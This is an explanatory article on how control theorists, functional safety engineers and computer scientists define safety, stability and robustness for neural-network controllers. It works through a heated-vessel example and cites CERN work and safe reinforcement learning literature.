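# Control theory, functional safety engineering and computer science in neural-network control: why they diverge and what has been done to join them

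## The three communities and the controller they share

A neural-network controller is a program that decides what a machine should do next. Its behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) lists several efforts to use such controllers at the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, including one network for regulating a cooling tower and another for steering particle beams.

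Three professions have a stake in such a program. Control theorists prove statements about how a machine and its controller behave together over time. Functional safety engineers argue, before an assessor or a regulator, that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable. Computer scientists train the network, and a different group of them checks it against precise logical statements.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

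Control engineers call the physical process the plant, whether it is a chemical vessel, an aircraft or a robot leg. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands and outside influences, determines what it does next. One temperature may be enough for a simple vessel, while a robot joint needs an angle and an angular velocity. A controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands. Fink and colleagues write the whole arrangement as three equations in discrete time:

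x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t),  y(t) = h(x(t), t),  u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t).

Here x is the state, y the measurement, u the command and r the reference, meaning the value the operator wants. The function f describes the plant, h the sensors and κ the controller.

In open-loop control, an engineer sends the plant a fixed sequence of commands and ignores the measurements. In a closed loop, each command changes what the controller measures next, so a small error can die out or grow over the following steps. Engineers can't tell which will happen by inspecting the controller alone.

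### One temperature, two requirements

Fink and colleagues distinguish what a process is for from what must not happen, using the example of a temperature that should stabilise around 30 °C and must never go above 60 °C. The process below uses those two numbers but is otherwise invented, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

Let x be the deviation from 30 °C, so that 60 °C corresponds to x = 30. From one time step to the next,

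x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The command u heats the vessel when positive and cools it when negative, and the hardware limits it to between −4 and 4. The disturbance w, perhaps a draught or a change in the feedstock, varies unpredictably between −1 and 1. The factor 1.1 makes the plant unstable because each step increases any existing deviation by a tenth, as in a reaction that releases more heat the hotter it runs. With no control or disturbance, a vessel that starts at 35 °C passes 60 °C on the 19th step. If w stays at +1, it passes 60 °C on the 11th.

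A simple hand-written controller is u = −0.6x, limited to between −4 and 4. Within about 6.7 degrees of the target, the limits have no effect and the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). From 35 °C, the controller commands −3, and without disturbance the temperature falls to 32.5 °C, then 31.25 °C. Further above the target, cooling runs at its maximum and recovery is slower. At 50 °C, the plant adds 2 degrees per step and full cooling removes 4.

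In the learned version of the example, a neural network supplies u.

### What a network is, and where it can sit

The networks that Fink and colleagues consider are feedforward networks, chains of layers without cycles. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to reproduce the hand-written rule exactly:

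u = ReLU(4 − 0.6x) − ReLU(−4 − 0.6x) − 4.

At x = 5 this gives 1 − 0 − 4 = −3, as before. A trained controller has the same form, but it may have thousands of units, and no person chose its weights individually, so reading the formula reveals little about how the controller behaves.

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. One way to do this is to have the network imitate a slower method, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. An engineer computes good commands with the slower method and then fits the network to them. The CERN cooling-tower network was trained this way.

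Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. For the vessel, a designer might set the reward after each step to −x². From x = 5, a trial command of +1 leads to 6.5 and a reward of −42.25, while −3 leads to 2.5 and a reward of −6.25, so the algorithm shifts the weights to make the cooling command more likely. Commands also have delayed effects, which are usually handled with actor-critic learning, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward of a command in a given state, and the algorithm uses those estimates to correct the first network. In their demonstration, a simulated robot with six joints learned to run after about 200,000 simulation steps.

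The reward −x² contains no 60 °C limit and penalizes 61 °C only slightly more than 59 °C. Vernade and colleagues point out that designers using these algorithms have to build any safety property into the costs, and that the controller may still violate it during learning.

Fink and colleagues distinguish three roles for a network in a control system:

- **Model of the plant.** The network takes the place of f, or supplements it. For the vessel, it would predict the next temperature from the present one and the command, and a conventional optimiser would choose commands from those predictions.
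- **Controller in the loop.** The network takes the place of κ and issues the commands itself.
- **Parameter estimator.** The network infers a property of the system from signal data. One CERN group uses a network to estimate a parameter of its radiation monitors; for the vessel, a network might estimate the factor 1.1 from a recorded stretch of temperatures.

The vessel's network has the middle role, in which its own mistakes return to it as inputs.

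### Control theory

People used feedback to regulate machines long before they could predict when it would work. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, designers built temperature regulators from the 17th century onwards, and it became clear during the 19th that feedback systems were prone to instability. The problem became pressing with the centrifugal governor, in which spinning balls close a valve as an engine speeds up. Windmills had governors from 1745, James Watt patented a version for the steam engine in 1788, and by 1868 England had more than 75,000, a figure that Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, take from an earlier history.

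A basic governor settled slightly off its target speed. The rule u = −0.6x has the same fault. When w stays at +1, the vessel comes to rest at 32 °C, where the cooling of 1.2 balances the plant's growth of 0.2 and the disturbance of 1. Around 1790 the Pérrier brothers added a mechanism that accumulates past error, now called integral action. Integral action removes the offset if the loop is stable.

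Control theory therefore began with the problem of whether a loop is stable. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that stability depends on the roots of an algebraic equation and worked out a criterion for third-order systems. Edward Routh solved the general case in 1877. Adolf Hurwitz solved it again in 1895 at the request of a colleague who designed water-turbine governors. Åström and Kumar note that neither man knew of the other's result. The vessel has a single root, the factor that multiplies x. Without control the root is 1.1, and deviations grow because it is above one. The hand-written rule lowers it to 0.5, so they shrink.

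Control became a separate discipline only in the middle of the 20th century. Its international federation was founded in 1956 and held its first world congress in Moscow in 1960. Åström and Kumar count respect for mathematical rigour among the field's hallmarks, and a control theorist's finished product is a theorem about the loop. For example, if the vessel under the hand-written rule starts within 6 degrees of 30 °C and every disturbance is between −1 and 1, then its deviation from 30 °C after t steps is at most 2 + 4 × 0.5^t degrees. This theorem covers infinitely many disturbance histories and all future time. However, its proof assumes, without evidence, that the factor really is 1.1, that the thermometer is accurate and that the cooling valve responds as commanded.

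### Functional safety

Functional safety engineers start from equipment failures, such as a thermometer that sticks or a valve that does not respond. Brazendale (1995), writing from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recounts in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that the process industries kept computers out of direct safety roles for decades and relied on relief valves, vents and relay-based trips. During the 1980s computers increasingly took over those roles. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) lists problems found in early installations: inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documentation that nobody had properly checked against the plant as built.

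The old approach of testing a system at the end of development was inadequate for computers. Brazendale argued that a computer has too many possible failure modes to test exhaustively, and that testing against a wrong specification will not reveal that it is wrong. He cited an HSE analysis of 34 control-system incidents, which suggested that the root cause of most was an inadequate specification. He conceded that the sample was too small for statistical significance, though studies of software faults suggested the same. The discipline's emphasis therefore shifted towards preventing mistakes throughout a system's life. The HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and full guidelines in 1987, and the demand that followed led to the international standard IEC 61508, published from 1998.

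The method begins with the equipment and the harm it could do. For each hazardous event, such as an explosion, engineers establish its consequences, its likelihood, the sequence of events that leads to it and the level of safety required. They then specify safety functions to reduce the risk. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's example, which fits the vessel, a valve opens and lets water in when the temperature reaches a certain value. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable it must be.

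The everyday controller is usually not one of these functions. Brazendale calls it good practice in the process industries to keep control and protection separate. On that view, an independent trip enforces the 60 °C limit, and the network matters chiefly for how often its errors would force the trip to act. A control theorist would be more likely to try to prove that the controller itself keeps the vessel below 60 °C.

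The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has a separate history. *Safety cases*, a paper on its development in Britain and Europe, reports that the nuclear field used it before the offshore industry did. It spread offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of July 1988, which killed 167 people. A public inquiry into the fire made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 put that into British law. Barrell (1992), who then ran the HSE's offshore division, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government review their controls.

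Functional safety engineers deliver a safety case and state the integrity level that each safety function has achieved. Their reader must decide whether the plant may run.

### Machine learning and formal methods

"Computer science" covers two groups here, and they differ from each other about as much as either differs from control theory.

Machine learning researchers wanted to get good behaviour from data when nobody could write down the rules. Vernade and colleagues date the emergence of neural networks in artificial intelligence to the 1980s, when researchers treated them as large families of functions that an optimiser could tune. Cognitive scientists looked for tuning procedures that resembled learning in the brain, and one result was Richard Sutton's 1988 temporal-difference algorithm, an ancestor of the critic described above. Researchers soon connected it with adaptive control, the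 branch of control theory in which a controller adjusts itself to a changing plant, and with dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's 1950s method for choosing sequences of decisions. Reinforcement learning and optimal control therefore rest on the same mathematics.

However, they come from different settings. Reinforcement learning developed mostly in simulators, which allow millions of trials and where a crash does no damage. Its practitioners deliver a trained model and its benchmark scores, which measure performance only under the test conditions. When Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in the joints of their trained running robot, as fresh lubrication might, its performance dropped drastically.

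Formal methods grew out of work in theoretical computer science on whether a program does what its specification requires. Practitioners write the requirement in a mathematical logic, such as linear temporal logic, which can express "at every future step, x is at most 30". A verifier then searches for a violation or tries to prove that none exists. It reports that the property holds, returns a counterexample, or reports that it could not decide. For the two-unit network above, a verifier would confirm that u = −4 for every x from 20 to 30, because both units output zero throughout that range. This result describes only the network, so drawing conclusions about the temperature also requires a model of the plant.

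A machine learning researcher testing the same network would run it from a sample of starting temperatures and report an average. The two groups also favor different network sizes. Large networks often perform better, but Fink and colleagues report that general-purpose model checking, a classic formal method, does not suit deep or high-dimensional ones. Much of the contact between the groups has come through adversarial examples, small changes to an input that produce unexpected or unsafe outputs.

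### Equivalent words

Some of the difficulty is only vocabulary, and a short glossary removes that part. The first two columns of terms follow the pairings that Vernade and colleagues drew up, with "plant" and "environment" added.

| Meaning | Control theory | Reinforcement learning | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical process | Plant | Environment | Equipment under control |
| The rule that issues commands | Controller | Policy | Control system of that equipment |
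| What the rule issues | Control input, u | Action, a | Output to an actuator |
| What the designer scores at each step | Cost, to minimise | Reward (negative cost), to maximise | No direct equivalent |
| Expected total from a state onwards | Cost-to-go | Value function, with the sign reversed | No direct equivalent |
| Outside influence on the process | Disturbance | Often implicit in the transition probabilities | Environmental condition |

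The symbols need the same care. The letter r usually stands for the reference (here 30 °C) in control theory and for the reward in reinforcement learning. Control theorists minimise a quantity called J, while many reinforcement learning papers maximise a quantity also called J.

The empty cells are harder to deal with than the synonyms. For example, functional safety has no running score to optimise, because its engineers ask how often a particular harm will occur and how bad it will be. A glossary also can't help with words that all three professions use with different meanings, including "safe", "robust", "verified" and "failure".

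Fink and colleagues wrote that the intersection of the perspectives of control theory, functional safety engineering and computer science "remains fragmented and challenging to navigate in ...". They based that judgement on a literature review and their own early experience at one laboratory. They are claiming both that the three disciplines' ideas do not fit together and that this makes safe learned controllers harder to build. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, and they did not measure it in their review.

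## What "safe", "stable" and "robust" mean in each community

Specialists disagree about what "safe" means. At a US National Science Foundation workshop in February 2025, participants applied the word to a quadrotor that never hits the ceiling, a network that withstands hostile inputs, miles driven without an accident, and a system that can communicate its own limitations. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), accepts that no single concise definition exists. For a controller in a closed loop, four definitions cover most uses of the word, and the vessel is simple enough to test all of them.

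### A set that the state never leaves

To a control theorist, a loop is safe if its state starts in a suitable set S and never leaves it. The set has to lie within whatever the requirements allow, which for the vessel means x ≤ 30. For a controller κ, the condition is:

if x is in S, then 1.1x + κ(x) + w is in S, for every w from −1 to 1.

A set with this property is an invariant set. Checking one step is enough, because the next step starts in S again.

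Under the hand-written rule, the set from −30 to 30 passes. At the upper edge the rule applies maximum cooling, and the worst disturbance gives 1.1·30 − 4 + 1 = 30. The same holds at the lower edge by symmetry. No larger interval would pass, since by the same calculation 31 would become 31.1.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) uses the related notion of a control-invariant set, in which every state has at least one permitted command that keeps the next state inside. This property describes the plant and its actuators, so a particular network may still choose the wrong command. If it commands −3.9 instead of −4 at x = 30, the worst disturbance takes the state to 30.1. Even full cooling then can't bring the state back to 30 while the disturbance stays at +1, because the excess over 30 grows by 10% at every step.

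Invariance also requires more than being under the limit now. If the vessel's limit were 65 °C, a temperature of 63 °C would meet it, but in the worst case even full cooling would only delay the crossing until the sixth step. A set can also be too small to be invariant. The interval from 29.5 to 30.5 °C lies well inside the set within which the controller can keep the temperature, but a single one-degree disturbance pushes the temperature out of the interval.

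A barrier function expresses the same idea in a form engineers can compute with. It is a function B of the state whose sign shows whether the state is in the safe set. Lunardi and colleagues define B to be zero or negative inside the set, so B(x) = |x| − 30 works for the vessel, and −B is the margin left before the edge. The state stays inside if the margin never shrinks by more than a fixed fraction, say a tenth, in one step. The hand-written rule meets this condition. At x = 0 the worst disturbance cuts the margin from 30 to 29, at x = 20 full cooling raises it from 10 to 11 despite the disturbance, and at x = 30 it stays at zero.

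For a plant with many state variables, the difficulty is finding the set. Lunardi and colleagues call exact computation generally intractable for nonlinear systems. Engineers therefore approximate the set numerically, often with another neural network, and lose every guarantee if the approximation is not exactly invariant.

### A bad thing that never happens

Formal methods practitioners inherited the word "safety" from work on concurrent programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove properties of programs whose processes run at the same time and can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. He distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

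His first example is a buffer that holds up to b messages. One process adds messages while another removes them, and the safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. To prove it, he checked that the program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. The argument for the vessel's set from −30 to 30 has the same form, with temperature in place of the number of messages.

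Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to P. P is a safety property if, for every sequence σ:

σ ∉ P implies that there is a step i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

σᵢ is the first i states of σ. The definition means that every violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing that follows can repair it. For example, "the temperature never exceeds 60 °C" is a safety property.

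This definition does not mention harm. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include serving requests in the order they arrive. Conversely, a requirement that matters to someone standing beside the vessel may not be a safety property. "If the temperature passes 55 °C, the relief valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, because however long the valve has stayed shut, it may still open. If the valve must open within ten steps, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be corrected later. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do, which is closer to "permitted" than to "harmless".

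The control theorist's definition and this one are nearly equivalent when applied to the same model and the same starting states. If no execution ever takes the vessel above 60 °C, then the states those executions visit form an invariant set within the limit. Neither definition uses probability, so one bad execution in a billion is enough to make the system unsafe under both.

### A budget for unsafe steps

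In reinforcement learning, probability is part of the definition. The designer adds a second per-step score to the reward, the cost c, and the policy must keep its expected total below a threshold ξ:

maximise E[Σ γᵣᵗ r(x(t), u(t))] subject to E[Σ γ꜀ᵗ c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ ξ.

Each sum runs over the steps of one episode. The expectation averages over starting states, disturbances and any randomness in the policy, and the discount factors γᵣ and γ꜀ reduce the weight of later steps. A problem in this form is a constrained Markov decision process, a model that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) takes from Altman (1999). For the vessel, let c be 1 when x is above 30 and 0 otherwise, so the undiscounted total is the number of steps spent above 60 °C.

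A trained policy that overheats the vessel in 1% of episodes, for five steps each time, has an expected undiscounted cost of 0.05. If ξ is 0.1, that is half the limit, so the policy counts as safe. It is unsafe by both earlier definitions, because one episode in a hundred leaves the set. A policy that overheats in one episode in a thousand, but for fifty steps, has the same expected cost, although a long excursion may be far more likely to burst the vessel. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ꜀ = 0.99, an unsafe step after 460 steps counts about a hundredth as much as one at the start.

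The expected-cost form is popular because cost accumulates in the same way as reward, so an algorithm can reuse its existing methods for reward when the two have the same discount factor. It combines them into a single value, V(r + λc) = V(r) + λV(c), where a negative λ penalises cost.

Wachi and colleagues describe seven constraint formulations in common use, and some are much stricter. The strictest require the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability one. They relate this to barrier functions, and for the vessel it is invariance in all but name, because it overlooks only events of probability zero. Another formulation limits the probability that any step of the episode is unsafe, and they note that control theorists in particular have studied it. A simple inequality connects it with the budget:

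P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

For the policy above, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.05. A designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to overheat can therefore guarantee it by imposing an undiscounted budget of 0.01. But that budget would reject the policy above, which meets the 1% limit.

The mismatch arises because a sum over steps can't express "at no point in the episode". *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by scoring the whole trajectory at once. The constraint function is 1 − δ − I, where I is 1 if every state of the episode lies in the safe set and 0 otherwise. Requiring its expectation to be at most zero is the same as requiring the probability of staying safe throughout to be at least 1 − δ.

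Mestres and colleagues also address safety during training, which the usual constraint on the finished policy does not cover. Over K updates of the policy, their bound on the violation holds with a probability of at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for each update. More updates therefore require more simulated episodes for the same confidence. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

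### A risk that society accepts

Functional safety engineers take their definition from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, better known as Guide 51. In it, harm is injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is a combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. For each hazardous event, the condition is:

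R(probability of harm, severity of harm) ≤ R(tolerable).

ISO/IEC do not prescribe how to combine the two quantities, so R need not be a product. They break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same temperature record can therefore be safe in a remote building and unsafe next to a canteen. The tolerable level depends on "the current values of society", so a vessel can also become unsafe without any change to its controller or temperature.

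*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) stresses that safety in this sense is neither binary nor absolute. It cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flight sectors, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Most people would call that safe, even though the logical property "no flight ends in a fatal accident" is false.

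A controller with a correct proof can still fail the risk test. Suppose the vessel's thermometer jams at a reading of 30 °C. The hand-written rule then issues no command, and if the disturbance stays at +1, the temperature climbs from 30 °C past 60 °C on the 15th step. The invariance theorem is still true, but it assumes that the controller receives the real temperature. Functional safety engineers would want to know how often such thermometers jam, who works nearby and whether a separate device would detect the problem.

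The policy that fails in 1% of episodes might pass. Suppose it runs one episode a day, backed up by an independent trip that should act before the vessel reaches 60 °C but fails one time in a thousand. The trip would have to act three or four times a year, and the vessel would overheat unchecked about once in 270 years. A regulator might accept that rate if the result is a spoiled batch, but not if it is an explosion in a town.

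The research literature in control theory defines safety by invariant sets, but not all control engineers use that definition. The *safety* entry in the automatic-control part of Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, refers to freedom from unacceptable risk and does not mention invariant sets.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 also recommends replacing "safe" wherever possible with a statement of the objective, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". Following this advice would prevent much of the confusion. Writers would then describe the vessel's network as a controller that keeps the temperature below 60 °C under stated conditions, instead of as a safe controller.

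### Stability and the Lyapunov function

Stability is defined relative to a target, which for the vessel is 30 °C. Vernade and colleagues first require the target to be an equilibrium, so that an undisturbed loop already there stays there. The loop is stable if trajectories that start near the target remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The command u = −0.1x makes the loop stable but not asymptotically stable, because it exactly cancels the growth of the deviation, and an undisturbed vessel at 35 °C stays at 35 °C. The hand-written rule halves the deviation at each step near the target, so the loop is asymptotically stable.

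The standard tool for proving this is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state something like an energy. With the target at zero and f as the plant, it is a function U that satisfies:

U(0) = 0, U(x) > 0 for every other x, and U(f(x, κ(x))) − U(x) ≤ 0.

For the vessel, U(x) = x² works only over a limited range. Under the hand-written rule and without disturbance, U falls whenever the deviation is below 40, and near the target it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. At a deviation of 40, when the vessel is at 70 °C, full cooling exactly balances the growth, and beyond that the temperature keeps rising.

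A proof of convergence requires U to decrease strictly everywhere except at the target. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, infers convergence from the weaker condition that some command can always keep U from rising. A vessel at exactly 70 °C is a counterexample, because full cooling keeps U constant and no permitted command can lower it.

El Mabsout separates stability from safety with an oven. An oven that never reaches 400 °F is safe, and one that settles at the desired 200 °F is stable. The vessel shows that a controller can have either quality without the other. Without disturbance, the weak controller u = −0.12x shrinks every deviation in the permitted range by 2% a step, so the loop is asymptotically stable. But if the disturbance stays at +1, a vessel that starts at 30 °C passes 60 °C on the 46th step. The controller u = −2.5 − 0.6(x − 25) is mistakenly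 set to target 55 °C. Once the temperature is between 53 and 57 °C, it stays there, so it never reaches the limit but also never returns to the required 30 °C.

El Mabsout counts stability among the notions of safety, because an unstable Segway-like robot can throw its rider. Alpern and Schneider would instead classify convergence as a liveness property. For example, no finite stretch of bad behaviour rules out "the temperature eventually comes within one degree of the target and stays there". They note that liveness proofs rest on a well-foundedness argument, which uses a quantity that can't decrease forever. A Lyapunov function is similar, but it can decrease forever, as when a deviation keeps halving without reaching zero.

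Reinforcement learning has no separate stability requirement, but a value function can sometimes be used to show stability. Vernade and colleagues show that for linear plants with quadratic costs and no discounting, the optimal cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function, because each step lowers it by exactly that step's cost. For the vessel with a cost of x² + u², ignoring disturbances and limits on u, the optimal cost-to-go is about 1.77x² and the optimal command is about −0.70x.

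Discounting can break this connection. With a cost function of x² + 100u² and a discount factor of 0.8, the optimal command is about −0.08x, and deviations grow by 2% a step. A learning algorithm that found this optimum exactly would produce an unstable loop, because the cost function penalizes cooling heavily and the discount gives less weight to later deviations.

### Why functional safety has a safe state instead

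Control theorists study how the closed loop behaves while the controller works. Functional safety engineers have to plan for the controller's failure, so they need a condition they can put the plant into without it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the definitions volume of IEC 61508, calls this a safe state and defines it as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC means the equipment under control. A Schneider Electric terminology guide gives almost the same wording from the process-industry standard IEC 61511-1. For an electric motor, reaching the safe state may only require removing the torque.

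Full cooling works for the vessel, but switching off does not, because any deviation grows without control. From 60 °C, without disturbance, full cooling lowers the temperature at once, and if nobody intervenes, the modelled temperature falls below 0 °C on the 21st step. The batch may be ruined. A control theorist would call the loop unstable because the temperature keeps moving away from its target, but the functional safety engineer has achieved the purpose of the safety function.

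The two ideas conflict more seriously when switching a plant off does not make it safe. An aircraft in flight still needs control, and a balancing robot falls if its motors are cut. The IEC draft allows for this in a note that some safe states exist "only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled". In those cases stability is part of the safe state, so removing a suspect controller is itself hazardous unless another controller takes over.

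The standard also rejects the older idea of "fail safe" as its basis, while accepting that it could help where failure modes are well defined and complexity is relatively low. A large neural network meets neither condition.

A newer definition, Electropedia's *safety* (2023) entry for electrical energy storage, is closer to control theory. Under it, a system is in a safe state only if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur. Like invariance, this definition covers the future, but its threshold is still a level of risk.

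### Robust against what?

"Robust" has the same trouble as "safe", because a robust controller withstands something and each community has a different something in mind.

Control theorists usually mean error in the model of the plant. Let the vessel's growth factor be a instead of 1.1. The largest deviation that full cooling can hold against the worst disturbance is then

(4 − 1) / (a − 1).

This gives 30 for a = 1.1, 20 for a = 1.15 and 15 for a = 1.2. An error of less than 5% in the factor can shrink the set by a third. With a factor of 1.15, a vessel at 55 °C, which the original theorem covers, can exceed 60 °C on the fifth step despite full cooling.

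Stability near the target is far less sensitive. Each step now multiplies the deviation by 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the deviation still shrinks as long as a is below 1.6. A control theorist could correctly call this loop robustly stable while its safe set was collapsing. In reinforcement learning, model error appears as the sim-to-real gap, El Mabsout's term for the difference between the simulator's dynamics and the real machine's.

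Machine learning researchers more often mean small changes to the network's input, such as those that produce adversarial examples. A controller is robust at x, for a radius ε and a tolerance τ, if

|κ(x + d) − κ(x)| ≤ τ for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x + d form a norm ball, and the choice of norm matters if the network has many inputs. The maximum norm lets each input shift by up to ε, whereas the Euclidean norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared shifts to ε. The vessel has one thermometer, so the ball is an interval. A reading error of half a degree changes the hand-written rule's command by at most 0.3. If the error recurs at every step, it acts as an additional disturbance of up to 0.3 and raises the largest long-run deviation from 2 to 2.6 degrees.

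*Science of Safe AI* observes that machine learning often equates safety with robustness to input changes within a norm ball. It also criticises the norm ball as narrow and artificial, since cameras in practice must cope with rain, fog and objects that someone has modified.

Functional safety engineers use "robust" to mean tolerant of faults and invalid inputs, which can lie far outside any such ball. For example, a broken thermometer might transmit −999 as its error code. The hand-written rule treats the code as extreme cold and heats at full power. Starting from 30 °C, the vessel passes 60 °C on the sixth step, even without disturbance. A range check that rejects implausible readings and switches to full cooling handles this fault. It doesn't catch a thermometer stuck at 30 °C, because that reading is plausible.

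In signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on signals that vary over time, robustness is a number that measures how far a signal is from violating a requirement, as El Mabsout explains. If the vessel's highest temperature in a run is 52 °C, the robustness with respect to the 60 °C limit is 8. That number describes only that run and does not show what would happen with a different plant, a perturbed reading or a broken thermometer.

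None of the three main kinds of robustness implies another, as three simple controllers show. The range check in the table switches to full cooling when a reading is outside −20 to 100 °C.

| Controller | Deviation stays within 20 if the growth factor is 1.15 | A half-degree reading error between 10 and 50 °C has little effect | Responds to a reading of −999 by cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Yes | Yes, the command changes by at most 0.3 | No, it heats |
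| The same rule with a range check and a flaw: full heating for readings from 40.0 to 40.1 °C | Yes | No, the command can change by 8 | Yes |
| A constant command of zero, with a range check | No | Yes, the command does not change | Yes |

The flawed rule would fail any adversarial test, because a change of a tenth of a degree can switch it from full cooling to full heating. But this flaw does not harm the vessel. Even with the larger growth factor and the worst disturbance, one step of full heating from 40.1 °C raises the temperature only to about 46.6 °C, and the rule then cools the vessel again. No small perturbation changes the constant command, but it lets the vessel overheat.

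## From a hazard to a requirement a network can be checked against

Fink and colleagues describe how, at CERN, a requirement such as the 60 °C limit passes through three people before anyone can check a network against it. A functional safety engineer carries out a risk analysis with other experts and writes a high-level safety requirement. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, such as a temperature bound. A formal methods expert then encodes the bound as a property that a verification tool can read. This often takes several rounds because the three professions use different notations and misunderstand one another.

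### The limit as a hazard

The safety engineer begins with the harm. For protecting people and plant at CERN, Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, describe a method called layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and how far each independent safeguard reduces that frequency. Any shortfall sets the safety integrity level of the new safety function. For the vessel, the first version of the requirement might be:

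*Overheating above 60 °C can rupture the vessel and injure people nearby. It may happen at most once in 10,000 years.*

The vessel's independent trip fails one time in a thousand, so the learned controller may rely on the trip at most once in ten years. At one run a day, this requires the probability that the controller relies on the trip in any given run to be at most 1 in 3,650, or about 0.027%.

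### The limit as a bound on the state

The control engineer writes something quite different:

x(t) ≤ 30 at every step t, for every starting deviation from −30 to 30 and every disturbance from −1 to 1.

The requirement no longer includes the injury, the people nearby or the frequency. The control engineer has added a model of the plant, a set of starting states and a limit on the disturbance. "At most once in 10,000 years" has become "never", which looks stricter but applies only while the assumptions hold. If a draught exceeds the disturbance limit of 1 twice a year, the requirement does not cover those occasions. The safety engineer therefore still needs to know how often this happens, but nobody in the sequence is responsible for finding out.

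The bound also applies to the real temperature, while the controller acts on a reading. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, a reading of 60 °C may mean a real temperature of 60.5 °C, which is outside the invariant set. An engineer who writes the requirement in terms of the reading has to lower the limit to 59.5 °C.

### The limit as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at this and every later step", and F means "at this or some later step". With e for the error in the reading, the formal methods expert might write:

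(−30 ≤ x ≤ 30) ∧ G(|w| ≤ 1 ∧ |e| ≤ 0.5) → G(x ≤ 30).

The assumptions come before the arrow and the guarantee comes after it. Every symbol now has one meaning, so two people with the same record of a run must agree on whether it satisfies the formula.

Suppose the vessel overheats at step 15 and a disturbance of 1.2 arrives at step 500. The disturbance violates the assumption, so the whole implication is true and the run counts as acceptable, which engineers may not want. This does not weaken a proof that covers every possible disturbance, because the proof must also cover a run that has the same first 15 steps but never violates the assumption. To judge recorded runs, however, engineers would need a different formula, in which x ≤ 30 must hold at least until the first step at which an assumption fails.

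A check can also cover a shorter period. Fink and colleagues call it a common simplification to check a temporal property over a limited number of steps. With the weak controller u = −0.12x, a vessel that starts at 30 °C exceeds the limit on the 46th step. The controller would still pass a 40-step check from that starting temperature, because the vessel has reached only 57.7 °C by step 40.

LTL cannot express the safety engineer's 0.027%, but a probabilistic logic can, by requiring a probability of at least 99.973% that x ≤ 30 holds throughout a day's run. To check that requirement, a tool needs the probability of each disturbance, but the control engineer supplied only the range from −1 to 1.

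Fink and colleagues also mention computation tree logic, in which an engineer can require that at least one possible execution has a property, as well as that all of them do. For example, an engineer can require that from every state the vessel reaches, some sequence of events leads back to 30 °C.

### From the loop to the network

All three versions concern the temperature, and a network outputs commands. Fink and colleagues distinguish temporal properties, which depend on feedback, from static properties, which relate a single input of the network to its output. A static property has the form

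x ∈ X implies κ(x) ∈ Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. Static properties are much easier to check, and a temporal property can sometimes be rewritten as one.

For the vessel the rewriting takes one line. If x is at most 30 and the worst disturbance is +1, the next deviation stays at or below 30 exactly when

κ(x) ≤ 29 − 1.1x.

Below about 52.7 °C, the hardware limit of 4 guarantees this for any network. At 55 °C the network may still heat at up to 1.5, and at 60 °C it must cool at full power. If the reading can be off by half a degree, the network must cool at full power for every reading from 59.5 to 60.5 °C. A network that satisfies the condition keeps the modelled vessel below its limit forever, however it behaves elsewhere.

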